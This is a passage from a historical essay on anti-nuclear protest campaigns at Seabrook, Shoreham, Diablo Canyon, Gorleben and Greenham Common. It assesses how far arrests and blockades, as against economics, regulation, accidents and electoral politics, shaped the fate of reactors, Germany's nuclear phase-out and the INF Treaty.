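New Hampshire had a long dispute over who should pay these costs. The state's Public Utilities Commission set the company's prices to cover its expenses and give investors a return on the plant they had paid for. Normally a power station counts towards prices only once it serves customers. But the commission had allowed the company to include "construction work in progress" (CWIP), so customers were paying Seabrook's financing costs years before they could use any of its electricity.

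The company had a reasonable case. If customers in the imaginary example paid the 10% interest each year, they would pay $300 million during the five years of building, but the debt on opening day would be $1 billion instead of $1,343 million, so later bills would be lower. But customers would lose their money if the plant never opened, and some would move away or die before it opened. They would also have to pay for any delay, at $100 million a year once the plant was complete, and the company would have less reason to finish quickly or to abandon the project.

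Electricity bills became an issue in the 1978 election for governor. Thomson defended the charge and lost to Hugh Gallen, who opposed it. The state banned the charge in 1979. According to a New Hampshire Supreme Court opinion (1980), the company owned half of Seabrook, had to pay half the construction costs, and had been using the charge to raise money for interest and dividends. After the ban, it had to find that money elsewhere.

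In 1984 the owners cancelled the second reactor, about a quarter built, after spending $800 million on it. The same year the company's regulators asked the state Supreme Court whether the ban also stopped a utility from charging customers for a plant it had abandoned. The court ruled that it did, in an opinion by Souter (1984), who later sat on the United States Supreme Court. The New Hampshire Office of the Consumer Advocate (2021) pointed this out when another utility tried to read the ruling differently.

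The company finished the first reactor in 1986 but could not start it. By then it owned about 35% of a project that had cost close to $7 billion, and it challenged the ban as unconstitutional. "Essentially, the company seeks a bailout," the court wrote in its ruling of 26 January 1988, quoted by the New Hampshire news site InDepthNH. Two days later the company filed for bankruptcy, becoming the first major investor-owned utility to do so since the Depression, according to the Los Angeles Times in *New Hampshire Utility Attempts to Reorganize*. Under its reorganisation plan, customers' prices would rise by 30 to 40%, whether or not the reactor ever ran.

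The ban probably did more to bankrupt the company than any occupation, and the people who passed it broke no law. The Alliance may have helped indirectly. It had published a pamphlet on the economics of nuclear power, and the detention of protesters in armories had put Seabrook on the front pages a year and a half before the election. But voters already knew that their bills were going up.

### Three Mile Island and the evacuation plans

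On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread what was happening and reduced the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor's core melted. The reactor building kept in nearly all the radiation. But for several days officials gave conflicting advice about whether people should leave, and more than 100,000 left.

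The accident immediately brought new people into the movement, and at least 50,000 attended an anti-nuclear rally in Washington that May. It also made investors less willing to buy the shares in Seabrook that the company was trying to sell. But the Clamshell Alliance remained divided. Only a few hundred people came to its "Turning Tide" rally in June, which left the Alliance deeply in debt.

The longest-lasting effect for the unfinished plants was a 1980 NRC rule that no reactor could get an operating licence unless authorities had a workable emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of it. Federal law gave states and counties no say over whether a reactor was safe, but they controlled the police, roads and schools that any evacuation would need. By refusing to take part, a state or county could now leave a finished plant without an acceptable plan, and therefore without a licence.

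Seabrook's ten-mile zone crossed the border into Massachusetts. New Hampshire supported the plant and could plan on behalf of its own reluctant towns, but in September 1986 Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit a plan for the towns on his side, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Clamshell Alliance campaigns against Seabrook Nuclear Power Plant, New Hampshire, 1976-1989*. The explosion at Chernobyl that April had made the subject urgent again. In 1988 the Massachusetts attorney general also argued that the bankrupt company and its partners could not afford to run the reactor safely, and an appeal board found enough merit in the argument to refer it to the full Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

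The refusal delayed Seabrook but did not stop it. In 1987 the NRC decided it could consider a utility's own plan when local officials would not cooperate. In June 1989 protesters climbed the fence on home-made ladders, and police arrested 687 of them, or more than 1,000 by other counts. The reactor went into service the following year.

### Shoreham

Local government had more success on Long Island. The Long Island Lighting Company was building a reactor at Shoreham, on the island's north shore. Wealthy residents of a village farther west had already fought the reactor's construction permit at long federal hearings in the early 1970s. On 3 June 1979, about ten weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, some 18,000 people marched on the plant in a demonstration that the Shad Alliance had organised on the Clamshell model. About 500 people climbed the fence, and police made 571 arrests.

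The company kept building. In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, concluded that no plan could get people out safely and refused to adopt one. The county had a stronger case than the people of New Hampshire because Long Island is narrow and its only road connections to the mainland are at the western end. People living east of Shoreham would have had to drive towards the accident to escape it.

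Mario Cuomo, the new governor of New York, backed the county. The company wrote its own plan and proposed to have its employees direct traffic, but state courts held that it had no authority to do so. It finished the reactor, received permission to test it at low power and then waited while interest accumulated, much as in the last line of the table. In 1989 it agreed to hand the plant over to the state for one dollar. In return, the state let it raise its prices to recover much of what it had spent.

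New York's governor closed Shoreham by using the state's power over the company's finances, though people sometimes say that protests closed it. The evacuation dispute had brought the plant to a standstill, but the NRC was by then ready to license it over the county's objections, and did so a few weeks after the company had agreed to give it up. The state could still offer or withhold money because its regulators set the company's prices. In New Hampshire, the governors of the late 1980s wanted Seabrook to run, and the opposition came from a neighboring state that had no control over the company's prices.

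The county's refusal came nearly four years after the arrests of June 1979, and the deal came almost ten years after them, with a second nuclear accident in between. The demonstration may have shown local politicians how many voters cared about Shoreham, but the 18,000 people who marched probably mattered more for that than the 500 who went over the fence.

### Diablo Canyon

The Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) began building two reactors at Diablo Canyon, near San Luis Obispo, in the late 1960s. Opponents asked regulators to look for earthquake faults near the site, without success. In 1972 a reporter came across a study by oil company geologists that described a fault about two and a half miles offshore, and regulators then required PG&E to redesign and strengthen the plant. This gave opponents a site-specific technical objection that regulators already accepted as serious.

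The Abalone Alliance, founded in 1977, copied the Clamshell Alliance's affinity groups and training. Police arrested 47 of its members at the gates of Diablo Canyon that August and 487 the next year. In September 1981, with the first reactor complete and PG&E about to receive permission to load fuel, the Alliance blockaded the plant for roughly two weeks. Police made about 1,900 arrests, more than at Seabrook in 1977. The NRC granted a licence for low-power tests during the blockade.

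Just as the blockade was ending, a 25-year-old engineer at PG&E found that the company had used the wrong drawing when it worked out where to strengthen one of the two reactors against earthquakes. The reactors were mirror images of each other, so some supports had been designed for the wrong places. In November the NRC suspended the licence it had granted two months earlier. Checks and repairs took about three years and by one estimate cost $3 billion.

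This delay came from an error that an employee found in the company's own drawings, and nothing in the usual accounts suggests that he was looking for it because of the blockade. The blockade may have affected what happened next, because a mistake discovered days after 1,900 arrests was national news and the regulator would have found it awkward to handle quietly. But the regulator had licensed the reactor as earthquake-resistant on the basis of a reversed drawing, and would have had to act anyway. The Alliance returned in 1984 and blockaded the gates repeatedly over four months. The first reactor began commercial operation in 1985.

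The plant's opponents later came closer to success by negotiating. In 2016 PG&E agreed with trade unions and environmental groups to close the reactors in 2024 and 2025. But after a heat wave caused power cuts in 2020 and forecasts of demand rose, California passed a law in 2022 to keep Diablo Canyon open until 2030. Demand for electricity had also affected the outcome at Wyhl, where weak demand helped to end the reactor project.

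On 2 April 2026 the NRC renewed Diablo Canyon's licences until November 2044 for one reactor and August 2045 for the other, according to POWER's *NRC Extends Operating License for California's Diablo Canyon Nuclear Plant*. State permission runs out earlier, in 2029 and 2030, and only the legislature can extend it. Mothers for Peace, a local group, still objects that the plant sits near several faults and that radiation may have made the older reactor vessel brittle, as the Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo Canyon Cleared to Operate Through 2045* (2026) reports.

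Other local people want the plant to stay open. In August 2026, 54 local officials asked the state to move quickly on an extension (Baustin, 2026, *Local officials push Sacramento to extend nuclear power plant operations*). Three days later, Governor Gavin Newsom said he would leave the decision to the next administration (Velie, 2026, *Newsom won’t extend Diablo Canyon operations past 2030*).

### How much the arrests contributed

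The campaigns with more arrests did not get better results. Diablo Canyon had the largest single protest by number of arrests, and both its reactors are running. Seabrook came second, and only one of its two planned reactors opened. Shoreham had the fewest arrests and is the only plant that closed. Three cases are too few to show that arrests are useless, and protesters may well have come in larger numbers to the plants that looked hardest to stop. But they are evidence against the idea that a bigger blockade would have been enough.

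The American nuclear industry was also in decline before any of these arrests. Utilities had ordered around forty reactors in 1973 but only a handful in 1975, the year before the Clamshell Alliance was founded. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis and grew much more slowly afterwards, so many utilities had ordered plants they did not need. Utilities later cancelled every reactor ordered in the late 1970s, including many whose sites protesters never occupied.

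*The origins of the protest movement against nuclear power* goes further and argues that the industry's decline helped cause the protests, reversing the usual explanation. In its account, changes in financial and energy markets weakened the industry in the early 1970s. Politicians and companies then defended it so openly that they gave people a visible target and a sense of injustice, with Seabrook as the model case. The argument fits New Hampshire quite well. The state's governor supported the company and its charges, and his hard line on bail gave the Alliance its two weeks of national attention. If this account is right, protests and failed reactors are linked partly because struggling projects attract protest.

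The protests may still have had an effect. A project that could survive falling demand or high interest rates can fail when it is also delayed, and this may have happened to Seabrook's second reactor. The Global Nonviolent Action Database gives the Seabrook campaign 7.5 points out of 10, partly because it "stalled construction for over a decade". This credits the Alliance with delays that were also caused by the Environmental Protection Agency, the company's lenders, the state legislature and the governor of Massachusetts, among others. Later studies have tried to separate such causes statistically, using cost data from many reactors.

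The arrests of 1977 had their clearest effect on the movement itself. Three dozen new groups formed within a year, and two of them organised the protests at Shoreham and Diablo Canyon. By the time of Three Mile Island, many communities already had people who knew how to hold a meeting, argue about reactor safety and organise a large demonstration. These people could put pressure on a county legislature as well as protest at a reactor site. At Shoreham, the county could refuse to take part in emergency planning, which the company could not easily get around, and the governor was willing to use his own powers too. At Diablo Canyon, the county took part in the planning, and the Abalone Alliance was left to block the road.

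## Gorleben, 1977 to 2023: blocking nuclear waste and the end of nuclear power in Germany

Gorleben is a village of about 600 people in the Wendland, a thinly populated farming district of Lower Saxony that lay on the border with East Germany. In February 1977 the state government chose it as the place where West Germany would reprocess and bury its nuclear waste. Opponents fought the plan for more than forty years and became best known for blocking the trains and lorries that carried waste to the village. The police got every shipment through, but nobody built the reprocessing plant or opened the repository. Germany shut down its last reactors in April 2023.

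### One site for every reactor

A large reactor discharges 20 to 30 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and the fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Operators can store it in pools at the plant only until the pools fill up. In 1976 the West German parliament required operators to reuse their spent fuel or dispose of it safely, and regulators then made new reactor licences depend on progress towards a disposal site. In 1977 judges held up construction at Brokdorf partly because nobody could show where its waste would go. Opponents who stopped the one planned disposal site could therefore hope to stop every new reactor in the country.

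The waste was also easy to find, because protesters knew roughly when a train would come and almost exactly where it had to go. The waste travelled in steel casks weighing more than 100 tonnes each, and the railway ended at Dannenberg, about 20 kilometres short of Gorleben. There a crane moved the casks onto lorries, which could take either of two roads.

Geology had little to do with the choice of Gorleben. In 1975 consultants had recommended three other salt domes in Lower Saxony. The geologist Gerd Lüttig said shortly before his death in 2010 that Ernst Albrecht, the head of the state government, mainly wanted to annoy East Germany, which had put its own repository at Morsleben, close to the border. taz's *Atommüll in Deutschland*, which recounts the conversation with Lüttig, adds that Albrecht expected little trouble from a poor, conservative district that needed jobs. Lüttig was recalling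 events more than thirty years old. If Albrecht did expect little trouble, he was wrong. Hundreds of people demonstrated in Gorleben on the evening of the announcement, and three weeks later 20,000 gathered at the site. Opponents could join a citizens' group that already existed because of a power company's earlier plan for a reactor at nearby Langendorf.

### The plant that Albrecht gave up

The original plan covered 12 square kilometres and included a reprocessing plant as well as the repository. The plant would dissolve spent fuel in acid to recover uranium and plutonium. In late March 1979 farmers from the Wendland drove their tractors to Hanover, the state capital, where about 100,000 people joined them. Albrecht was holding a public hearing there with experts for and against the plant. The accident at Three Mile Island happened the same week.

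On 16 May Albrecht told the state parliament that the reprocessing plant could be made safe but that he could not carry it through politically. Politicians seldom admit so plainly that opposition changed their minds. At Wyhl, for example, Späth had cited low demand for electricity. However, the protest that preceded Albrecht's decision was overwhelmingly lawful, and the American accident had strengthened it at the right moment. Albrecht also kept the plan for a repository.

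The industry then tried to build the plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. Work began in 1985, police cleared a protest camp there in January 1986, and the head of the local district refused to sign the permits. In 1989 the utilities gave up. The protests had made the project slow and expensive, but giving up was also easier because the utilities could have their fuel reprocessed more cheaply in France.

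That alternative reduced the opponents' leverage over the reactors. Operators could meet the disposal rule with foreign reprocessing contracts and progress in exploring the salt at Gorleben, so no reactor had to close for lack of a German reprocessing plant. But France and Britain would not keep the waste, and the German government planned to send it to Gorleben when it came back.

### The Free Republic of Wendland

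Drilling to test the salt began in 1979. After small occupations of two drilling sites failed, about 5,000 people walked to a third, known as 1004, on 3 May 1980, and several hundred stayed. They built a village of huts, declared it the "Free Republic of Wendland", issued passports and ran a radio station.

On 4 June several thousand police cleared the camp. The occupiers sat on the ground and let the police carry them away, and bulldozers flattened the huts. The drilling then went ahead. As a site occupation, the camp achieved far less than the one at Wyhl, delaying one borehole by a month.

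The local organisation lasted much longer than the camp. Unlike the scattered members of the Clamshell Alliance, the protesters in the Wendland were neighbours. Farmers had their own association, whose members built a timber meeting house by the mine in 2010. Since the late 1980s people have also met in the woods every Sunday to pray, usually 10 to 30 of them according to taz.

### Thirteen transports

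Between 1995 and 2011, thirteen transports brought 113 casks of highly radioactive waste to a hall beside the mine, where they were to be stored until a permanent repository was available. Thousands of protesters sat on the rails and roads. Farmers blocked junctions with tractors, and a few people locked themselves to the track. The Daily Herald describes days of cat-and-mouse between police and protesters.

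In March 1997 around 30,000 police protected a shipment of six casks, in an operation that cost more than 100 million marks (about €50 million). In March 2001 a handful of protesters fixed their arms into concrete beneath the rails and held up the train for about sixteen hours, forcing it to reverse to the previous station. The November 2010 transport took about 92 hours, with roughly 20,000 police on duty, and cost Lower Saxony alone more than €20 million. The last transport, a year later, took about 126 hours.

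These delays, unlike those at Seabrook, did little direct harm to the power companies, whose reactors kept running while the casks sat on the track. Taxpayers paid for the police. The blockades could only succeed by persuading politicians that the transports were not worth the trouble.

A contamination scandal stopped the trains for far longer than any blockade did. In 1998 the public learned that the industry had known for years about casks with too much radioactivity on their outer surfaces. Angela Merkel, then environment minister, suspended the transports, and none reached Gorleben for almost three years.

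Most blockaders acted openly and waited for the police to carry them off, but some tactics were harder to classify. In 2010 hundreds of people announced in advance, under their own names, that they would damage the railway by digging the stones out from under the rails. Others secretly hung metal hooks on overhead power lines, which was clearly sabotage. Obstructing trains was also dangerous. In 2004 a train carrying waste to Gorleben killed Sébastien Briat, a young French protester, on the track in Lorraine.

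The protests changed how Germany handled its nuclear waste. A 2002 law required operators to build interim stores at their own plants and, from July 2005, banned them from sending spent fuel abroad for reprocessing. This greatly reduced the number of waste shipments. In 2013 Lower Saxony also secured a promise that the remaining casks from France and Britain would go somewhere other than Gorleben. But these changes also removed much of the opponents' leverage, because reactors with their own stores no longer needed to send waste to Gorleben.

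### What became of the salt dome

By 2013 the government had explored Gorleben for more than thirty years without seriously examining anywhere else. Opponents had long said that the state was building a repository there and calling it exploration. In 2009 Wolfram König, a senior federal radiation protection official, admitted that the mine was bigger than exploration required. In 2013 parliament restarted the search, with the whole country under consideration.

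In September 2020 the BGE, the federal company in charge of the search, excluded Gorleben because the salt was in contact with groundwater and the rock above it was too thin, as the protesters had argued for decades. It excluded another 78 of 139 salt domes by the same method, according to World Nuclear News' *Gorleben shuts after exclusion from repository site search*, and kept 90 areas covering 54% of the country.

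taz suspects that the long resistance was a major reason for the exclusion. The fate of the other 78 domes makes this doubtful, since hardly anyone had protested at most of them. The protesters probably had more influence on the decision to restart the search. Had the Wendland been as quiet as Albrecht expected, the government might have finished the repository before anyone compared it with other sites. Wolfgang Ehmke, the citizens' group's spokesman, says that almost €2 billion had gone into the salt by then. Some politicians wanted to keep the option open all the same. Bavaria had agreed to the new search along with the other fifteen states, but its environment minister challenged the process over Gorleben shortly before the 2020 report, as Clean Energy Wire reported.

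Workers began putting the excavated salt back into the mine in November 2024 and expect to finish filling the tunnels by mid-2027, before moving on to the two shafts. But the casks are still in the hall next door, whose licence runs out in 2034. In June 2026 the hall's operator applied to keep them there for another 20 years, and the citizens' group protested in Berlin, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Nukleare Entsorgung* (2026) and an earlier Deutschlandfunk bulletin.

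Germany still has no repository for this waste. In October 2026 the BGE narrowed its search to less than 5% of the country, and a site is due by 2050, as Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Endlagersuche wird konkreter* reports. *Endlagersuche* (Paul, 2026) mentions the Bavarian Forest and the Harz mountains among the places that might be suitable.

### From the 2000 agreement to the last reactors

The Green Party, founded in 1980, gave the anti-nuclear movement a way into government. Several Wendland protesters became Green politicians. The Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power while in office, turned against it after fallout from Chernobyl reached Germany in 1986. In 1998 the two parties formed a national government, although the Greens had won only 6.7% of the vote.

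In 2000 this government and the power companies agreed to phase out nuclear power. Each reactor could produce only a fixed amount more electricity, based on a working life of about 32 years, which put the last closures in the early 2020s. Many protesters considered the agreement a defeat because it promised the companies some twenty years of undisturbed operation. Jürgen Trittin, the Green environment minister, urged party members not to join the blockade of a waste train in March 2001, but thousands of people took part.

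Merkel, by then chancellor in a coalition with the pro-business Free Democrats, extended the reactors' lives in autumn 2010 by an average of twelve years. The transport that November drew some of the largest crowds in the campaign's history. So the movement was already mobilised when, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three reactor cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes.

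Fukushima is one of the clearest examples of a trigger event. Merkel suspended the extension within three days and took eight older reactors offline. About 250,000 people demonstrated across Germany in the weeks after the accident. On 27 March her party lost Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, and a Green took the office that Filbinger had held during the Wyhl occupation. In June parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The government later let the last three run until 15 April 2023, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut gas supplies.

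Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, attribute the decision both to long campaigning and to the sudden rise in perceived risk. Germany had agreed to give up nuclear power eleven years before Fukushima, so the accident cannot explain the original policy, though it does explain why the 2010 extension lasted only a few months. Without Fukushima, the last reactors would probably have run into the 2030s, and a later government could have extended their lives again.

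France also had a large anti-nuclear movement in the 1970s, but it did not abandon nuclear power after the Fukushima accident. The German movement had two advantages. Proportional representation allowed a small party to enter parliament and then government, which the French voting system makes much harder. Germany also had far fewer reactors to close, and it got about a quarter of its electricity from nuclear power, compared with about three quarters in France.

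It is much harder to say how much the law-breaking contributed. The blockades kept nuclear power in the news through the 1990s and 2000s, when nobody was building new reactors and there were few other occasions to protest. They also supplied the Greens with activists and a cause. But the Greens needed voters and coalition partners, most of whom never joined a blockade, and Chernobyl did more than any blockade to change the Social Democrats' position.

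### Deaths from coal

Critics say the phase-out killed people, because coal-fired power stations replaced much of the lost electricity. Jarvis and colleagues tried to measure this using hourly data on German electricity from 2010 to 2017. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how much each power station would produce at a given level of demand. They then compared two versions of those years, one with the actual closures and one in which the closed reactors kept running.

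The closures removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this, net imports about 10 and gas about 8. The researchers estimated the extra pollution from each plant and, using earlier health studies, the resulting deaths, which came to more than 1,100 a year. At $7.9 million per life, these deaths account for $8.7 billion of a total cost of about $12 billion a year.

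As a check, they used readings from air pollution monitors near the power stations and counted only people living within 20 kilometres. This gave damage from early deaths of $4.3 billion a year, about half as much, or some 540 deaths at the same value per life. The 2020 version was a working paper that had not been peer reviewed. The journal version, *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out* (2022), puts the total cost at €3 to €8 billion a year and reaches the same main conclusion.

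Closing reactors also removes the risk of an accident, but a rough calculation suggests that this benefit is much smaller than the cost of $12 billion a year. Jarvis and colleagues cite estimates of $330 to $750 billion for the cost of Fukushima. Even at the top of that range, the ten reactors closed by 2017 would together have needed at least a 1.6% chance of an accident each year to justify the cost of closing them. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, with two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors have about a 0.14% chance of such an accident each year, so avoiding it would be worth around $1 billion a year at most. Two accidents are very little data, and German reactors may have been safer or less safe than average, but their risk would have to be more than ten times this estimate to justify the cost.

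Opponents of nuclear power usually reply that coal is to blame for the deaths, and that Germany could have closed its coal plants faster. They also regard the phase-out and the growth of renewable energy as parts of one policy, so they see little sense in assuming that Germany would have built as many wind turbines and solar panels if it had kept its reactors. This argument has some merit. Renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, from 52 to 112 gigawatts, while coal output stayed roughly level. But according to the study, coal output would have fallen without the phase-out.

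Jarvis and colleagues anticipated the objection about renewables and reran their model assuming that, without the phase-out, Germany would have produced 30 terawatt-hours less renewable electricity by 2017. They consider this an upper limit, based on how far the government raised its targets in 2011. If that figure is right, the extra renewables replaced more than half of a typical year's lost nuclear output by the end of the period, but much less in the early years. The reply about coal is stronger as a criticism of governments than as a defence of closing reactors first, because a country that can build wind turbines quickly can use them to replace coal while its reactors keep running.

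The estimate also affects how one judges the protests. If they were responsible for a third of the phase-out, they were also responsible for a third of its costs and a third of any reduction in accident risk. Most Germans seem to have thought the exchange worthwhile in 2015, when 81% supported the phase-out in a survey.

### German policy in 2026

Friedrich Merz, the Christian Democrat who became chancellor in 2025, disagrees. In January 2026 he called the exit a serious strategic mistake, as the Estonian broadcaster ERR reported in *Merzi sõnul oli tuumajaamade sulgemine suur viga*. In March he said he regretted the decision but could not reverse it. His Social Democratic coalition partners oppose new reactors, and the only other majority would need votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany, which he refuses to work with, according to ERR's *Merz*.

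People also disagree about whether a return to nuclear power is practical. In June 2026 a group of former plant managers told the government that restarting closed reactors was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). But dismantling has already begun. Many supporters now favour small modular reactors, which are built in factories, but the head of RWE, the country's largest power company, says private firms cannot finance them. Specialists in the economy ministry reportedly have doubts about them too, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026).

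Other European governments are moving back towards nuclear power, and Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) treats Germany as the big open question. Germany's phase-out has so far remained in place, although the chancellor thinks it was wrong. This may have less to do with public fear of reactors than with the Social Democrats' votes and the cost of rebuilding partly dismantled plants.

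## Greenham Common, 1981 to 2000: disobedience against a technology the state thought vital

Protesters had fewer opportunities to stop nuclear weapons than nuclear power stations, because governments buy the weapons for their own use and regard them as essential to national survival. The best known campaign of civil disobedience against nuclear weapons was at Greenham Common, an airbase near Newbury, west of London, where the United States planned to station cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that carry a nuclear warhead. Women camped outside the fence from September 1981 to September 2000. They failed to keep the missiles out. The United States later removed the missiles under a treaty with the Soviet Union, and historians disagree about whether the protests helped bring about the treaty.

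### Earlier law-breaking against the bomb

In 1958 a small crew of American pacifists set out to sail the Golden Rule, a 30-foot ketch, into the part of the Pacific where the United States was testing nuclear weapons. The skipper, Albert Bigelow, was a former naval commander. The Coast Guard stopped the boat five nautical miles from Honolulu, and a court sentenced the crew to 60 days in jail. The tests went ahead, but the arrests made news around the world. A second boat sailed into the zone that summer, and the Golden Rule's voyage later inspired the Canadian group that became Greenpeace.

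In Britain the philosopher Bertrand Russell and others founded the Committee of 100 in 1960, when lawful campaigning for disarmament seemed to be making no progress. In September 1961 police arrested more than 1,300 people at a sit-down in Trafalgar Square, a few days after a court jailed Russell, who was 89. The Committee then planned to occupy airbases, and the government prosecuted six organisers under the Official Secrets Act. They wanted to argue that nuclear weapons endangered Britain, but its highest court held that judges could not overrule the government on how to defend the country. The Committee dissolved in 1968.

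In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The sociologist David Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, treats this as a partial success for the international movement against testing, which worked mostly by legal means. But the number of tests rose afterwards, because governments could still test underground.

### The camp

In December 1979 NATO responded to the SS-20, a new mobile Soviet missile with three warheads. It offered talks and said that if these failed it would deploy 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe from 1983 (Wilson Center, *Whither Pax Atomica?*). Britain agreed to put 96 of the cruise missiles at Greenham Common. Many Europeans feared that the new weapons would make it easier to fight a nuclear war confined to Europe.

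On 5 September 1981 a group of women who had walked from Cardiff reached the base, and some chained themselves to the fence. The march had attracted little attention, so they stayed. The following February they decided only women could live at the camp. Many spoke as mothers protecting their children, which led some newspapers to ask why they weren't at home with their children.

The first blockade, in March 1982, involved 250 women and led to 34 arrests. Newbury's council evicted the camp that September, and within days the women set up another nearby. On 12 December, 30,000 women held hands around the nine-mile fence and hung pictures of their children on it. This was the camp's most famous protest, and it was largely lawful. Just after midnight on New Year's Day 1983, 44 women climbed the fence and danced on the half-built missile shelters. Police arrested all of them, and 36 went to prison.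 That April, about 70,000 people formed a 14-mile chain between the base and two nuclear weapons factories.

Fence-cutting, which had helped to split the Clamshell Alliance at Seabrook in 1979, became an ordinary tactic at Greenham. In October 1983 women dressed as witches so that the police would think they were holding a Halloween party, then cut down about four miles of the fence. They had kept their plan secret, which does not fit Rawls's definition of civil disobedience, but they cut the fence in front of the police and many were arrested.

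The camp had much less local support than the occupiers at Wyhl. A few residents offered baths and food, but some pubs refused to serve the women, and vigilantes attacked the camp. Shopkeepers, retired officers and others formed a group called Ratepayers Against the Greenham Encampments.

### The missiles arrive and leave

The first cruise missiles arrived in November 1983, on schedule. On 11 December 50,000 women surrounded the base and pulled down parts of the fence, and police made hundreds of arrests. The British government had little electoral reason to give way, because Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives had won a large majority in June against a Labour Party that promised to refuse the missiles. Victory in the Falklands War and a divided opposition had also helped her, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of cruise missiles.

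In a crisis the missile launchers would have left the base to hide in the countryside, and their crews regularly practised doing so. The women and their supporters used telephone trees to warn each other when a convoy was leaving, then followed or blocked it. This made the exercises harder to keep secret but did not stop them.

The authorities evicted the women again in April 1984, and many were back by nightfall. New by-laws then made it an offence to enter the base without permission, and courts sent hundreds of women to prison. In 1990 the House of Lords ruled the by-laws unlawful because they interfered with local people's ancient rights over the common. The ruling was a legal victory over the trespass convictions, but it did not affect whether the missiles could stay.

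In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The last cruise missiles left Greenham under the treaty in 1991. Some women stayed until September 2000 to protest against Trident, Britain's submarine-launched nuclear missiles, and to secure a memorial on the site.

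### The zero option

The treaty closely followed the zero option, a proposal Reagan announced in November 1981 under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its existing ones. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, the historian Lawrence Wittner traces the proposal to Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who distrusted arms control. Several officials later said they had expected the Soviets to refuse, which would allow the deployment to go ahead.

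They also wanted an answer to the protests. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the idea "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe". On the evening of the announcement, Richard Burt of the State Department told Mary Kaldor, a British disarmament campaigner, that the idea came from her movement's banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20". Burt chuckled as he said this, and his remark would be weak evidence on its own, but Reagan and several of his advisers also linked the idea to public opinion.

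The women at Greenham can hardly have influenced this decision, because their camp was ten weeks old and few people had heard of it. Any influence protest had on the zero option came from the much larger and mostly lawful European demonstrations.

### Evidence that protest moved the leaders

Wittner also draws evidence from the six years between the proposal and the treaty. He interviewed many former officials for *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. Robert McFarlane, later Reagan's national security adviser, recalled chairing a White House group set up to counter the Nuclear Freeze, an American campaign to halt the arms race on both sides. He ordered the group's members and their deputies to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. At the end of 1982 George Shultz, the secretary of state, warned Reagan that allied governments could not withstand the pressure against the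 missiles unless Washington made reasonable proposals. The Dutch government was so unsure of parliament's support that it put off its decision on the missiles until 1985.

Polling also provides evidence, though mostly second-hand. Richard Wirthlin, who planned Reagan's 1984 campaign, remembered the public's fear of nuclear war as "a huge vulnerability". For part of that summer, he and his colleagues thought Walter Mondale, who supported the Freeze, had a real chance of winning. Reagan softened his language and met the Soviet foreign minister that September. He then won 49 of the 50 states, so the vulnerability can't have been decisive with voters, but his advisers had acted on it.

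The testimony Wittner collected is valuable because, like Albrecht's admission in Lower Saxony, it is rare. Meyer warns that memoirs and interviews tend to miss a movement's influence. But most of what Wittner collected concerns how the administration talked and negotiated. Shultz said the administration wanted to look reasonable so that Europeans would accept the deployment, which they eventually did.

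The protests may have mattered more by making the offer hard to withdraw. When Gorbachev moved to accept the zero option in 1987, many Western officials no longer wanted it. Thatcher admitted she had gone along with it only because she hoped the Soviets would never agree. Shultz thought abandoning it after defending it throughout the protests would be "political dynamite".

Public opinion also removed a late obstacle in West Germany. Chancellor Helmut Kohl had insisted that his country's 72 ageing Pershing IA missiles were not part of the negotiations, but in August 1987 he agreed to give them up. Gassert, in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, argues that Kohl yielded mainly to voters and to a likely majority in parliament. Gassert thinks the peace movement had failed to stop deployment but had helped to turn Germans towards disarmament. Other scholars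 attribute the change in opinion to Gorbachev's popularity. Kohl also wanted to save a planned visit by the East German leader, which Moscow could have blocked.

### The missiles, Gorbachev and the bargain

George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice-president and successor, rejected Wittner's explanation and credited military strength instead. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," he said in 1992. ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016), an oral history of the negotiations, also credits NATO's unity and Gorbachev's realisation that having no missiles on either side was better than facing the Pershings.

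Gorbachev gave this explanation some support. He told The Moscow Times (2012) that Soviet leaders had come to see their missile deployment as a mistake, because it had let the Americans put Pershing IIs within five minutes of Moscow. An interview given 25 years later is imperfect evidence, but he had said much the same in private at the time. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, by Savranskaya and Blanton, quotes him calling the Pershings "a gun pressed to our temple" while preparing for a summit.

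If this account is right, a victory for the protesters in 1983 might have prevented the treaty, since the United States would have had no missiles to trade. However, the deployment did not produce a bargain at first. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks when the missiles arrived and returned only in March 1985, the month Gorbachev took power. The more immediate threat to the Soviet Union was also in West Germany, where the Pershing II missiles could reach their targets within minutes. The cruise missiles at Greenham flew slower than sound and would have taken hours. They were removed because the treaty covered the whole class of missiles.

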